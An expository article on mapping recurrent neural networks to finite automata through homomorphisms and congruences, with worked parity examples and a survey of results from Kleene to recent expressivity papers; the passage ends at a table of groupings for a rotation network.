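# Homomorphisms from neural networks to automata, and their use in interpreting and verifying learned computation

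## Automata, and neural networks as state machines

A finite automaton is an abstract machine that reads a sequence of symbols one at a time and moves among a finite set of states. A recurrent neural network also reads a sequence one item at a time, but its state is a list of real numbers, and its rule for changing state is learned in training rather than designed. Researchers who want to know what such a network has learned often try to match it to an automaton. An exact match is a homomorphism, a map from network states to automaton states under which every step of the network corresponds to a step of the automaton. If such a map exists, researchers can use the automaton's small transition table to determine what the network does on inputs of any length.

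The standard small example is parity, the task of tracking whether the number of 1s so far in a string of 0s and 1s is even or odd. Van Rossem and Saxe (2025), in *Algorithm Development in Neural Networks*, trained a recurrent network on short strings and found that its error also went to zero on much longer ones, tested up to length 10,000. This is good evidence that the network learned something like a general method, but tests up to a finite length can't establish that it works for strings of every length.

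### Semiautomata and automata

An alphabet is a finite set $\Sigma$ of symbols, or letters. A string is a finite sequence of letters. The empty string $\varepsilon$ has no letters. For parity, the alphabet is $\{0,1\}$.

A semiautomaton is a triple $(Q, \Sigma, \delta)$, where $Q$ is a finite set of states, $\Sigma$ is the alphabet and $\delta: Q \times \Sigma \to Q$ is the transition function, which gives the next state for each current state and letter. The parity machine has two states, and its transition function can be written as a table.

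| Current state | Next state on 0 | Next state on 1 |
|---|---|---|
| even | even | odd |
| odd | odd | even |

If the machine starts in "even", the string 1011 takes it to odd, odd, even and then odd. We extend $\delta$ from letters to strings by applying it one letter at a time: $\delta(q,\varepsilon)=q$, and $\delta(q,w\sigma)=\delta(\delta(q,w),\sigma)$ for a string $w$ followed by a letter $\sigma$. In this notation, $\delta(\text{even}, 1011)=\text{odd}$.

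An automaton is a semiautomaton plus a start state and outputs. For parity, the start state is "even", and the outputs are 0 at "even" and 1 at "odd". When there are only two possible outputs, one can instead mark some states as accepting, and the automaton accepts a string if it finishes in one of them. The distinction between automata and semiautomata matters because very different automata can share a semiautomaton. For example, starting the parity automaton at "odd" would reverse its answer on every string. Assigning output 0 to both states would make it always output 0, even though its transitions would be unchanged.

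(Authors differ on when the output comes. Van Rossem and Saxe attach it to the state the machine has just entered, while Knorozova and Ronca (2023), in *On The Expressivity of Recurrent Neural Cascades*, compute it from the previous state and the current letter. The second convention covers the first, since those two things determine the new state.)

Each column of the table is a function from states to states. The column for 0 maps each state to itself, and the column for 1 swaps the two states. In general, each letter $\sigma$ induces a function $\delta_\sigma: Q \to Q$ with $\delta_\sigma(q)=\delta(q,\sigma)$. A string also induces a function, found by applying the functions of its letters in the order the letters arrive. For example, 1011 induces a swap, the identity, and two more swaps, which together equal a single swap.

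The transition monoid is the set of all functions that strings induce, with composition as its operation. A monoid is a set with an associative operation and an identity element; here the identity is the function induced by the empty string. For parity, the monoid has two elements, because strings with an even number of 1s induce the identity and strings with an odd number induce the swap. *Transformers Learn Shortcuts to Automata* (Liu, Ash and colleagues, 2022) identifies this monoid as the cyclic group of order 2, which is equivalent to addition modulo 2.

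The infinitely many input strings therefore induce only two functions. Strings that induce the same function are interchangeable anywhere inside a longer string, so deleting two consecutive 1s from a parity input does not change the final state. Every semiautomaton with $n$ states has finitely many such functions, because there are only $n^n$ functions from a set of $n$ states to itself. But $n^n$ grows quickly, and a monoid can be far larger than the state set it acts on, since five states allow 3,125 functions.

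Machines with the same number of states can differ in how their letters change those states. A latch, which records whether any 1 has occurred yet, has the states "no" and "yes". The letter 0 leaves the state alone, and the letter 1 sends both states to "yes". Its monoid has two elements, as parity's does, but one of them merges the states, and no later input can undo the merger, whereas in parity a second 1 undoes the first. Knorozova and Ronca call a function a permutation if it reaches every state and a reset if it sends every state to the same one, and much of their theory of what different networks can compute depends on that distinction. One of the semiautomata that Liu and colleagues draw is a Rubik's Cube, whose states are the arrangements of the cube and whose letters are moves. Its functions are all reversible, as in parity, but the order of the moves matters, unlike the order of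 the letters in a parity string.

### Recurrent networks in the same terms

Drop the requirement that the sets be finite, and a recurrent network satisfies the same definition. Knorozova and Ronca make this explicit by treating both objects as dynamical systems. A system in their sense has a set $U$ of inputs, a set $X$ of states, a next-state function $f: X \times U \to X$, an initial state, a set of outputs and an output function. It runs by the rule

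$$x_t = f(x_{t-1}, u_t),$$

where $u_t$ is the input at time $t$. They require $f$ and the output function to be continuous, so that states close together have successors close together. An automaton is then a system whose sets are finite, and the continuity requirement costs it nothing, because every function on a finite set of separate points is continuous.

In the simplest recurrent network, the Elman network, the next-state function is one layer of neurons:

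$$f(x,u) = \alpha(Wx + Vu + b).$$

The vector $x$ holds one number per neuron, $W$ and $V$ are matrices of weights, $b$ is a vector of offsets, and $\alpha$ is a fixed nonlinear function that acts on each coordinate. Other designs use more elaborate formulas, but the picture survives as long as "state" covers everything that passes from one step to the next. (In an LSTM, a common recurrent design, that means two vectors and not one.)

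The network also takes letters as numbers, and an input encoding specifies which real-valued inputs count as which letter. Bollig (2026), in *Verification of Neural Networks*, uses the usual one-hot encoding, which gives each letter a vector with a 1 in its own position and 0 elsewhere. He notes that the numbers 0 and 1 are enough for a two-letter alphabet.

For concreteness, here is a recurrent network that computes parity with two neurons. Write $\mathrm{ReLU}(z)$ for the larger of $z$ and 0, start both neurons at 0, and let

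$$x_1' = \mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 + x_2 - u), \qquad x_2' = \mathrm{ReLU}(u - x_1 - x_2),$$

with output $x_1 + x_2$. Since $\mathrm{ReLU}(z)+\mathrm{ReLU}(-z)=|z|$, the sum $p = x_1 + x_2$ changes by the rule $p' = |p - u|$. When $p$ and $u$ are each 0 or 1, that rule is exactly the parity table, with 0 for "even" and 1 for "odd".

On the string 1011 the state vector runs through $(0,1)$, $(1,0)$, $(0,0)$ and $(0,1)$. From the start state $(0,0)$ the network reaches only these three vectors, so it uses three states where the parity machine has two. Both $(0,1)$ and $(1,0)$ stand for "odd"; they differ only in whether the latest letter was a 1 or a 0, which doesn't affect any later output. If the same network starts at $(3,0)$, successive 1s take the output down through 2 and 1 to 0, which isn't parity. A definition of what it means for this network to run the parity machine must therefore allow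 several vectors to represent one machine state, and must apply to only part of the state space.

Side by side, the two kinds of object look like this.

| | Automaton | Recurrent network |
|---|---|---|
| States | a finite set $Q$ | vectors of real numbers |
| Inputs | letters of $\Sigma$ | vectors that encode the letters |
| Next state | $\delta(q,\sigma)$, from a table | $f(x,u)$, from a formula with learned weights |
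| Start | a state in $Q$ | an initial vector |
| Output | a label for each state | a function of the state vector |

Bollig accordingly describes a recurrent network as an infinite automaton, and Liu and colleagues call it an infinite semiautomaton. Having infinitely many states makes a network harder to analyse. For example, it is easy to check whether a finite automaton accepts at least one string by following the arrows from the start state, marking each state on arrival, and stopping when no new ones turn up. Bollig proves that no algorithm can answer the same question in every case for recurrent networks with ReLU neurons and exact rational arithmetic. Most other useful questions about a network's behaviour on all strings are at least as hard, and he concludes that we need to look for suitable abstractions or restrictions.

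Real computers store numbers with finitely many bits, so every actual network is already a finite automaton. *Transformers are Inherently Succinct* (Bergsträßer, Cotterell and Lin, 2025) includes the proposition that a recurrent network whose state consists of $D$ numbers of $k$ bits each is a finite automaton with $2^{kD}$ states. One of van Rossem and Saxe's parity networks has 100 neurons. At 32 bits per neuron, it has $2^{3200}$ states by this count, a number with 964 digits, while the parity machine has two. Nobody could write down or search the larger automaton, and it would explain nothing that the weights don't. It would be more interesting to find a small machine inside it.

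Transformers, the architecture behind most large language models, resemble state machines less directly because they keep no single vector that they update from one letter to the next. Bergsträßer and colleagues define a transformer as a function of the whole string. Each letter becomes a vector, and then a fixed series of layers recomputes the vector at every position, using an operation called attention to bring in information from other positions. The number of layers doesn't grow with the string and is typically much smaller than the number of letters, so the layers can't carry out the machine's steps one by one. Liu and colleagues show that a transformer can still get the right answers by combining the functions that letters induce, instead of following the states those functions produce. For parity a single layer is enough, since attention can effectively count the 1s in parallel and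 the rest of the layer can reduce the count modulo 2. The states "even" and "odd" may then appear only in the final answer, and there is no sequence of network states to match with the machine's.

### From nerve nets to automata

Neural networks and automata have been compared since both subjects began. In *A Logical Calculus of the Ideas Immanent in Nervous Activity*, McCulloch and Pitts (1943) modelled the neuron as an all-or-none device that fires if enough of its excitatory inputs, and none of its inhibitory inputs, were active the moment before. They could describe nets without "circles", or closed loops of connections, in propositional logic, but they needed more complex logic for nets with them.

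The logician Stephen Kleene spent August 1951 at the RAND Corporation studying nets with circles. He found the earlier paper's treatment of them obscure, and after finding an apparent counterexample to one of its formulas, he stopped trying to decipher it and worked independently. In the resulting memorandum, *Representation of Events in Nerve Nets and Finite Automata* (Kleene, 1951), he asked which properties of its past input a net can register by firing a particular neuron. He showed that a net without circles can respond only to what happened within some fixed number of recent moments. A single circle removes this limit. If an input neuron is connected to a second neuron that also excites itself, then once the input has fired, the second neuron fires at every later moment, as in the latch described earlier. Parity also needs a circle, because a letter arbitrarily far back can change the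 answer.

Kleene then generalised from nerve nets to finite automata, which are devices with finitely many parts and finitely many possible conditions for each part, where the condition of every inner part depends only on conditions at the previous moment. McCulloch–Pitts nets are a special case. Kleene observed that if an automaton has $r$ states in all, its present state determines only which of $r$ classes its entire past belongs to. All pasts in the same class have the same consequences from then on.

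Kleene also showed that the possible classes of pasts are those that can be built from events of fixed length with three operations: one event or another, one event after another, and any number of repetitions. He called these regular events, and computer scientists now call them regular languages. He proved that every state of a finite automaton represents a regular event, and that for every regular event there is a nerve net that represents it. McCulloch–Pitts neurons can therefore produce any behaviour that a finite automaton can. The work was published in 1956, and Pin (2025) writes in *Mathematical Foundations of Automata Theory* that Kleene's theorem is usually considered the starting point of the field. In 1959 Rabin and Scott listed nerve nets among the first of many equivalent definitions of a finite automaton.

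The textbook version is in Minsky's *Computation* (1967), which proved that every finite-state machine can be simulated by some neural net. *Minsky's neural automata* (2002) outlines the construction, which uses one detecting neuron for each pair of a state and a letter, and one more neuron for each possible output. Parity has two states and two letters, so it needs four detectors. When a 1 arrives in state "odd", the detector for that pair fires, which means that the machine is now in "even". The detector for a 0 arriving in "even" means the same thing, so here too the network has more states than the machine. People still design recurrent networks with automata in mind. For example, *Yggdrasil* (2026) gives a construction that lets its architecture track any finite automaton.

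Whoever builds Minsky's net knows which neuron stands for which pair, and so can read the machine's state off the firing pattern. Training a network produces no such mapping, only weights that give the right answers on the strings somebody checked. Right answers on strings up to length 10,000 are too weak a test of whether the network is running a given machine, because it might fail on a longer string. Requiring a one-to-one match of states is too strict, because even the two-neuron parity network fails it. We need a criterion between these two, based on the network's states and how it moves among them.

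## What a homomorphism is and what it certifies

Knorozova and Ronca give a criterion of this kind for a map $\psi$ (psi) from network states to machine states. Letting the network take a step and then applying $\psi$ must always give the same machine state as applying $\psi$ first and then letting the machine take a step on the matching letter.

### The definition

Let the network have state space $X$, a set $U$ of allowed inputs and next-state function $f$, and let $(Q,\Sigma,\delta)$ be a semiautomaton. The definition also needs an input encoding, now written as a function $\lambda: U \to \Sigma$, and an invariant set $X' \subseteq X$, which the network never leaves under the allowed inputs. This means that $f(x,u) \in X'$ whenever $x \in X'$ and $u \in U$.

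A homomorphism is then a continuous, surjective function $\psi: X' \to Q$ with

$$\psi(f(x,u)) = \delta(\psi(x), \lambda(u)) \quad \text{for every } x \in X' \text{ and } u \in U.$$

"Surjective" means that every machine state has at least one network state that maps to it. Knorozova and Ronca write the equation with the same $u$ on both sides because they build the encoding into the machine, which reads real inputs through $\lambda$.

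The two-neuron parity network from before satisfies the definition. Its invariant set consists of the three vectors it reaches from $(0,0)$, and $\psi$ maps $(0,0)$ to "even" and the other two to "odd". Three vectors and two letters give six cases to check.

| Network state | $\psi$ | Next state on 0 | $\psi$ | Next state on 1 | $\psi$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $(0,0)$ | even | $(0,0)$ | even | $(0,1)$ | odd |
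| $(1,0)$ | odd | $(1,0)$ | odd | $(0,0)$ | even |
| $(0,1)$ | odd | $(1,0)$ | odd | $(0,0)$ | even |

The column for each letter matches the parity table. Two vectors map to the state "odd", which the definition allows. Network states that map to the same machine state form an equivalence class.

The same network shows that the invariant set can't always be the whole state space. From $(0.5, 0)$, a 1 takes the network to $(0, 0.5)$, and every further 1 leaves it there. If an input leaves a network state unchanged, the matching letter must leave the matching machine state unchanged. But the letter 1 always switches the parity machine to its other state, so $\psi$ can't send $(0, 0.5)$ to either state. Therefore, no homomorphism onto the parity machine can cover the network's whole state space.

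The equation is much older than its use on trained networks. The entry *Automata, homomorphism of*, in the Encyclopedia of Mathematics, uses three maps, one each for inputs, states and outputs, with one equation for next states and another for outputs. If the automata have start states, the state map must also send one start state to the other. Knorozova and Ronca leave outputs and start states out of the definition and deal with them separately. They also require the map to be continuous, which holds automatically between finite machines. *Approximate Homomorphisms and Convergent Representations in Transducers* (Cifuentes, 2026) keeps all three maps in a definition for machines with random transitions, where probabilities must match after $\psi$ groups the states. It then loosens the equalities to allow some error.

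*DTRNN based on sigmoid units* states the condition region by region for discrete-time recurrent networks. Each machine state $q$ gets a nonempty region $X_q$ of the network's state space. The regions must not overlap, but they need not fill the space. If letter $\sigma$ takes the machine from $q$ to $r$, then the network's step on $\sigma$ must carry all of $X_q$ into $X_r$. This is the same requirement as before, with $X_q$ as the set of network states that $\psi$ sends to $q$, but it is often easier to check in this form.

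### Which inputs count as letters

Knorozova and Ronca call the input encoding a symbol grounding and require it to be continuous and surjective. Suppose a network accepts every real number from −1 to 1 and the alphabet has two letters. A continuous function on an interval can't jump between two separate values, so an encoding defined on the whole interval would use only one letter and fail to be surjective. Some real inputs must therefore stand for no letter, and the set $U$ excludes them.

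An encoding may represent each letter by a single real number or by a range of them. Knorozova and Ronca call an encoding robust if, for each letter, every input in some ball of nonzero radius represents that letter. Noise that keeps the input inside the ball then doesn't change the letter. The homomorphism equation must hold for every input in $U$, so a wider encoding makes the condition harder for the network to satisfy and the guarantee stronger.

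### From one step to strings of every length

Write $f(x, u_1 \dots u_n)$ for the state the network reaches from $x$ after the inputs $u_1, \dots, u_n$. If $\psi$ is a homomorphism on $X'$, then for every $x$ in $X'$ and every $n$,

$$\psi(f(x, u_1 \dots u_n)) = \delta(\psi(x), \lambda(u_1) \dots \lambda(u_n)).$$

The proof is by induction on $n$. With no inputs, both sides equal $\psi(x)$. Now assume the equation for $n-1$ inputs, and let $y = f(x, u_1 \dots u_{n-1})$. Since $X'$ is invariant, $y$ lies in $X'$, so the one-step equation applies to it:

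$$\psi(f(y, u_n)) = \delta(\psi(y), \lambda(u_n)) = \delta\big(\delta(\psi(x), \lambda(u_1) \dots \lambda(u_{n-1})),\, \lambda(u_n)\big).$$

The last expression is the machine's state after all $n$ letters, which completes the proof.

No error builds up along the way, because the one-step equation is exact and holds again at each new state. Tests up to length 10,000 could not establish this. But the equation must hold at every state in $X'$, and there are usually infinitely many, so one has to prove it and can't just check a sample.

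So far this concerns states only. To conclude anything about the network's answers, we need a condition on its outputs. Let $o(x)$ be the output symbol at state $x$, after whatever thresholding turns a real number into a symbol. The condition is that states in the same class give the same symbol:

$$\psi(x) = \psi(x') \ \text{ implies } \ o(x) = o(x').$$

One can then label each machine state $q$ with the symbol $\theta(q)$ that all its network states share, so that $o(x) = \theta(\psi(x))$. If the network starts at $x_0$ in $X'$, its output after $u_1, \dots, u_n$ is

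$$\theta\big(\delta(\psi(x_0), \lambda(u_1) \dots \lambda(u_n))\big).$$

For strings of any length, the network's output is exactly the output of an automaton with start state $\psi(x_0)$ and labels $\theta$.

The output condition rules out some networks whose transitions track parity correctly, such as the two-neuron network started at $(3,0)$. The sum $p$ of its two neurons changes by the rule $p' = |p-u|$. If $p$ is a whole number, an input of 1 flips its parity and an input of 0 leaves it unchanged. Mapping each vector of nonnegative whole numbers, including $(3,0)$, to the parity of its sum is therefore a homomorphism onto the parity machine. But the network outputs the sum itself, so states with sums 3 and 1 produce different outputs even though they belong to the same class. Outputting the sum modulo 2 instead would satisfy the condition without changing the transitions, but the answers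 would be reversed because the network starts in the odd class.

### A single neuron that computes parity

Knorozova and Ronca also describe a one-neuron network for parity, with a continuous range of states. The neuron multiplies its state by its input where an ordinary neuron would add them. With weight 2 its rule is

$$f(x, v) = \tanh(2xv),$$

where $\tanh$ is an increasing, S-shaped function with values between −1 and 1. Encode bit 0 as $v = +1$ and bit 1 as $v = -1$. Let the band $[-1, -0.762]$ stand for "even" and the band $[0.762, 1]$ for "odd". The number 0.762 is $\tanh(1)$ to three places.

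Suppose the state $x$ is in the odd band and the next bit is 0. Then $2xv = 2x$ lies between 1.523 and 2. Because $\tanh$ is increasing, the new state lies between 0.909 and 0.964, which is inside the odd band. If the next bit is 1, the product has the opposite sign. Since $\tanh(-z) = -\tanh(z)$, the new state lies between −0.964 and −0.909, inside the even band. The same calculation with signs reversed covers states that begin in the even band. The state therefore stays in its band when the bit is 0 and moves to the other band when the bit is 1. So the two bands together are an invariant set, and the function that maps each of their infinitely many states to its band is a homomorphism onto the parity machine.

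Here is the neuron on the string 1011, starting from −1.

| Bit | $v$ | New state | Band |
|---|---|---|---|
| (start) | | −1.000 | even |
| 1 | −1 | 0.964 | odd |
| 0 | +1 | 0.959 | odd |
| 1 | −1 | −0.958 | even |
| 1 | −1 | 0.958 | odd |

The string has three 1s, and the neuron finishes in the odd band. The sign of its value $x$ gives the parity. The homomorphism discards the magnitude, which changes from $|x|$ to $\tanh(2|x|)$ on either bit, so it depends only on the number of bits read and settles near 0.958.

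The inputs needn't be exactly ±1. At the inner edge of the odd band, an input of 0.657 gives $2 \times 0.762 \times 0.657 \approx 1$, and $\tanh(1)$ is the edge again. Any weaker positive input would push that state out of the band. The same bands therefore work if every $v \geq 0.657$ counts as a 0 and every $v \leq -0.657$ counts as a 1.

### What continuity demands

The machine's states are separate points, so a continuous $\psi$ can't change value gradually. Around each state in the invariant set $X'$ there must be some distance within which every other state in $X'$ belongs to the same class, so a state of one class can't be the limit of states from another. The two bands of the parity neuron satisfy this easily because they are 1.523 apart.

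Continuity also determines the value of $\psi$ at the limit of a sequence of states. Knorozova and Ronca (2024) use this in *On the Expressivity of Recurrent Neural Cascades with Identity* for letters that leave every machine state unchanged, as 0 does in parity. If the network receives such a letter repeatedly and its states converge to a point in the invariant set, then $\psi$ has the same value at that point as at every state in the sequence.

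Classes can come arbitrarily close to each other if the point where they would meet is missing from $X'$. For the parity neuron, let $X'$ be all of $[-1, 1]$ except 0, count every positive input $v$ as a 0 and every negative $v$ as a 1, and let $\psi$ read off the sign of the state. The sign of $\tanh(2xv)$ is always the sign of $x$ times the sign of $v$, so the equation holds exactly. The map is also continuous, because all numbers close enough to a nonzero number share its sign. But there is no gap between the classes. If the inputs are ±0.25, each step at least halves the state's distance from zero, and after about 150 bits the state is too small for a 32-bit number format. It then rounds to 0 and stays there, so the neuron fails on actual hardware even though the sign map is a homomorphism over the real numbers.

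Requiring the invariant set to be closed and bounded fixes this, because a continuous $\psi$ on such a set always keeps the classes at least some positive distance apart. For the bands, with inputs of exactly ±1, the new states also land at least 0.036 inside the band's edges, far more than any rounding error, so the proof still holds in computer arithmetic.

Changing the arithmetic can change what a network can compute. Nowak, Cotterell and Boumasmoud (2026), in *An Algebraic View of the Expressivity of Recurrent Language Models*, studied diagonal state-space models, a family of recurrent networks in which each coordinate of the state has its own multiplier. With floating-point arithmetic and nonnegative multipliers, these networks can't count modulo any even number, so they can't compute parity, which is counting modulo 2. With unsigned integers instead, the same architecture can count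 modulo every even number. A certificate over the reals therefore applies to an idealised network, and one has to check separately that it holds for the arithmetic in use.

Noise in the states leads to a similar requirement. According to *DTRNN based on sigmoid units*, Casey's *The Dynamics of Discrete-Time Computation* (1996) proved that a network that runs a finite automaton robustly must divide its state space into disjoint closed sets, one per machine state, each with some interior. On $[-1,1]$, the two bands meet this requirement, but the sign map's classes do not. Casey also drew the corollary that recurrent networks with noisy states can perform only finite-state computations. The proof of the corollary was faulty because it relied on details of the theorem's proof rather than on the theorem as stated. Casey's *Correction to Proof That Recurrent Neural Networks Can Robustly Recognize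 Only Regular Languages* addresses the error.

### From homomorphism to behaviour, and back

Two propositions by Knorozova and Ronca connect homomorphisms with input-output behaviour, one in each direction.

Proposition 1 states that if a network has an invariant set with a homomorphism $\psi$ onto a semiautomaton, then for every automaton built on that semiautomaton, there is a system with the network's dynamics and the automaton's behaviour. The system's initial state can be any $x_0$ that $\psi$ sends to the automaton's start state, and such an $x_0$ exists because $\psi$ is surjective. The system's output at $x$ is the automaton's output at $\psi(x)$. The induction above then shows that the system and the automaton behave the same. One set of dynamics can therefore reproduce the behaviour of all the automata that share the parity semiautomaton.

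The proposition lets us choose the output function. This suits Knorozova and Ronca, who want to know what an architecture could compute with suitable weights, and who approximate the chosen output function with an ordinary feedforward network. A trained network already has an output layer, so we have to check the output condition directly as well as finding a homomorphism on the states.

Proposition 2 goes in the other direction, from behaviour to structure. Suppose a network gives the same outputs as some automaton on every input sequence, and the outputs are separate symbols. Suppose also that the automaton is connected (each state can be reached by some string) and reduced (no two states behave alike on all future inputs). Then the network has an invariant set with a homomorphism onto the automaton's semiautomaton.

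For a finite automaton, let $X'$ be the set of network states that some input sequence reaches from the start. This set is invariant, since one more input leads to another reachable state. For each $x$ in $X'$, pick an input sequence $w$ that reaches it, and let $\psi(x)$ be the automaton's state after $w$.

This does not depend on the choice of $w$. If $w$ and $w'$ both lead the network to $x$, its outputs from then on are the same in both cases, because they depend only on $x$ and the inputs that follow. The automaton gives the same outputs as the network, so its states after $w$ and $w'$ behave alike on all future inputs. Since the automaton is reduced, they are the same state.

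The homomorphism equation follows because if $w$ reaches $x$, then $w$ followed by $u$ reaches $f(x,u)$. Surjectivity follows because the automaton is connected.

To prove continuity, we choose for each pair of distinct machine states a test string that makes their outputs differ at its end. The output at the end of each test is a continuous function of the network state where the test began, and it takes only discrete values, so it is constant on states in $X'$ close enough to $x$. A finite automaton has finitely many pairs of states, so there are finitely many tests and one distance works for all of them. Every state in $X'$ within that distance of $x$ agrees with $x$ on every test and therefore belongs to the same class.

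The requirement that the automaton be reduced cannot be dropped. A four-state machine that counts 1s modulo 4 but outputs only whether the count is even or odd computes parity. The $\tanh$ neuron also computes parity exactly, but it has no homomorphism onto this machine. With inputs of ±1, the strings 11 and 00 take the neuron from any given state to the same next state, whereas 11 advances the counter by two and 00 leaves it unchanged. A network that reproduces a behaviour exactly is therefore guaranteed a homomorphism only onto the minimal automaton for that behaviour.

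Earlier theorems contain much of this. Casey showed in 1996 that a recurrent network performing a finite-state computation must organise its state space to mirror the minimal machine for that computation. For abstract machines without any continuity, Goguen proved that every machine whose states are all reachable has exactly one homomorphism onto the minimal machine with the same behaviour. For a network, $\psi$ is likewise unique on the reachable states, because once it sends the initial state to the start state, the one-step equation fixes its value at each of them.

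I think the importance of Proposition 2 for interpretation is clear enough: it doesn't depend on how anyone obtained the network.

This holds for any network size, weights and training method, so a network that computes parity must contain the even and odd classes that researchers look for inside it. It also follows that if a type of network can't carry a homomorphism onto a given minimal machine, no network of that type computes the machine's behaviour. Knorozova and Ronca's impossibility theorems use this step.

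The premise is strong, however, because the network must be right on every string. The proposition also guarantees only that a suitable $\psi$ exists on the reachable states. It gives no formula for $\psi$, and the classes might have very complicated shapes.

### What the certificate leaves open

A proof that $\psi$ is a homomorphism covers only inputs in $U$. If the parity neuron receives $v = 0$, its state becomes 0 and stays there, so a single such input permanently erases its memory. A weak input can do less harm. From state 0.8, an input of 0.3 leads to about 0.446, which is between the bands, but later inputs of ±1 bring the state back into the correct band. The proof for the bands covers neither case. It also takes the encoding as given, so it doesn't rule out errors that arise when an earlier component delivers −1 for a bit that was 0.

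The same issue arises with start states. A neuron that starts at 0 stays there. If it starts at −0.1, which is also outside the bands, successive inputs of ±1 raise its distance from zero to 0.197, 0.375, 0.636 and then 0.854, and it tracks parity correctly from there on. A start outside the invariant set may therefore be harmless, but this needs a separate proof. A start inside the set can also be wrong. From +1, the neuron follows the parity machine faithfully but reverses every answer.

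The designer of a neuron with two bands already knows $\psi$, but for a trained network it has to be found, and the definition only provides a way to check a candidate. Van Rossem and Saxe build a candidate from the network's own runs. They treat the hidden vector after each input sequence as a state and follow the transitions. If enough vectors overlap, every transition eventually leads to a state already found, which gives a finite automaton. In general, the vectors can't be expected to overlap exactly. Started at −1, the $\tanh$ neuron gets slightly closer to ±0.958 with every bit and, in exact arithmetic, never returns to an earlier value, so the list of states would grow forever. Somebody has to decide which vectors to merge and then show that the merged classes satisfy the one-step equation.

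## The equivalence classes a state map induces

A state map groups network states into equivalence classes, one for each machine state. The names of the machine states are arbitrary, so only the grouping matters, and we can look for a homomorphism by looking for a suitable grouping.

### Groupings that every input respects

Write $x \sim x'$ when $\psi(x) = \psi(x')$. If $\psi$ is a homomorphism and $x \sim x'$, then for every allowed input $u$,

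$$\psi(f(x,u)) = \delta(\psi(x), \lambda(u)) = \delta(\psi(x'), \lambda(u)) = \psi(f(x',u)),$$

so $f(x,u) \sim f(x',u)$. An equivalence relation with this property is a congruence: equivalent states always step to equivalent states.

Conversely, any congruence on the invariant set $X'$ defines a machine, called the quotient, whose states are the congruence classes. On input $u$, the quotient moves from $[x]$ to $[f(x,u)]$, where $[x]$ is the class that contains $x$. The congruence condition ensures that the next class is the same whichever member of $[x]$ is used to compute it. The map $x \mapsto [x]$ satisfies the one-step equation by construction. The quotient is a semiautomaton if there are finitely many classes and any two inputs that encode the same letter lead to equivalent states. The map is continuous if no state in one class is a limit of states in another.

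Most groupings fail the congruence test. The two-neuron parity network reaches three vectors, which can be grouped in five ways. Keeping all three separate is a congruence, and so is merging them all. Each of the other three groupings merges two vectors and keeps the third separate.

- Grouping by the second neuron's value puts $(0,0)$ with $(1,0)$. The letter 1 takes them to $(0,1)$ and $(0,0)$, which are in different classes.
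- Grouping by the first neuron's value puts $(0,0)$ with $(0,1)$. The letter 0 takes them to $(0,0)$ and $(1,0)$, which are again in different classes.
- Grouping $(1,0)$ with $(0,1)$ passes on both letters, and its quotient is the parity machine.

So neither neuron alone carries the state of a two-state machine here, even though anyone could read its value.

### States with the same future

A congruence can ignore what the network outputs. To bring outputs in, call two states behaviourally equivalent, written $x \approx x'$, if

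$$o(f(x,w)) = o(f(x',w)) \quad \text{for every input sequence } w,$$

including the empty one. No continuation separates them.

The same idea applied to strings is called Myhill–Nerode equivalence. Two strings are equivalent if the required outputs agree whenever we append the same string to both. For parity, 1 and 1011 are equivalent, but 1 and 11 are not, since their outputs differ even with nothing appended. By the Myhill–Nerode theorem, the equivalence classes for a regular language correspond one-to-one with the states of its minimal automaton. *Lifted State Hypothesis in Large Language Models* (Park and Choi, 2026) starts from this theorem. Kleene's 1951 classes of pasts are similar, but an automaton with redundant states can put two pasts in different classes even when their required outputs agree for every continuation.

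The relation $\approx$ is a congruence, because if some $w$ separated $f(x,u)$ from $f(x',u)$, then $u$ followed by $w$ would separate $x$ from $x'$. The relation also preserves outputs, because the empty sequence is one of the tests.

Behavioural equivalence, $\approx$, is the coarsest output-preserving congruence. *Global Coherence* (2026), a paper on teams of cooperating agents, gives a short proof. Suppose a state map preserves outputs and gives $x$ and $x'$ the same value. By the congruence property, the states reached from $x$ and $x'$ after the same input also share a value, and by induction this holds after any input sequence $w$. Since the map preserves outputs, the outputs after every $w$ agree, so $x \approx x'$.

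The quotient by $\approx$, taken over the states the network can reach, is the minimal automaton. If some continuation gives different outputs after two strings, any automaton that reproduces the network's behaviour must be in different states after those strings, because a continuation from a single state can give only one output. Every such automaton therefore needs at least one state per equivalence class of strings, and the quotient has exactly one per class.

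The definition requires agreement on every continuation, which is a much stronger condition than agreement on the next output. Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, illustrate the difference with a version of Connect-4 in which players drop discs into seven columns until the board is full. The state is the number of discs in each column, and a move is valid if its column has room. Any two boards with no full column allow the same next moves. For one pair they draw, the shortest sequence of moves that separates the boards has length 4, yet about $8.8 \times 10^{27}$ sequences of length 29 fail to separate them. A model that always gives every column equal probability would predict a valid move in more than 99% of states on a board with 1,000 rows.

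Vafa and colleagues test whether a model gives the same continuations after two strings that lead to the same state, and different continuations after strings that lead to different states. They trained transformers on taxi routes through Manhattan and reconstructed a street map from the models' continuations. Nearly all the predicted turns were valid, but the map bore little resemblance to Manhattan's streets.

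Restricting the continuations can merge classes but not split them, and the resulting equivalence may not be a congruence. Grouping boards by which next moves they allow, for example, doesn't give one, because two boards can allow the same moves now but different moves after the same disc is played. Park and Choi define an equivalence of this restricted kind for language models, in which two inputs are equivalent if the model's relevant behaviour agrees across a chosen set of contexts. Their definition doesn't guarantee that each class has a well-defined next state for each input symbol.

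On a finite machine, we can find the equivalence classes without trying infinitely many continuations. The procedure starts with one class per output, splits any class whose members go to different classes on the same letter, and repeats until nothing splits. Each round of splitting adds at least one class, so a machine with $n$ states needs fewer than $n$ rounds. Blair and Pollack (1995), in *Analysis of Dynamical Recognizers*, applied this procedure to recurrent networks, starting from the division into accepting and rejecting states. They proved that if every class eventually has a single next class for each letter, the resulting automaton models the network exactly. But on a network with infinitely many states, the splitting may never end.

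### Finer and coarser maps

A map $\psi$ refines a map $\varphi$ if $\varphi$ merges every pair of states that $\psi$ merges. In that case, $\varphi$ is $\psi$ followed by a homomorphism from $\psi$'s automaton to $\varphi$'s.

Suppose a network's state is a point $(a,b)$ in the plane. Reading 0 leaves the point unchanged, and reading 1 rotates it a quarter-turn around the origin to $(-b,a)$. Starting from $(1,0)$, successive 1s move the state to $(0,1)$, $(-1,0)$, $(0,-1)$ and back to $(1,0)$, so its position records the number of 1s modulo 4. Here are four ways to group the four positions, which are labelled by their counts modulo 4.

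| Grouping | Machine | Preserves "is the count odd?" | Preserves "is it divisible by 4?" |
|---|---|---|---|
| {0}, {1}, {2}, {3} | counter modulo 4 | yes | yes |
| {0, 2}, {1, 3} | parity machine | yes | no |
| {0, 1}, {2, 3} | none, since a 1 takes 0 to 1 and 1 to 2 | no | no |
| {0, 1, 2, 3} | one state | no | no |

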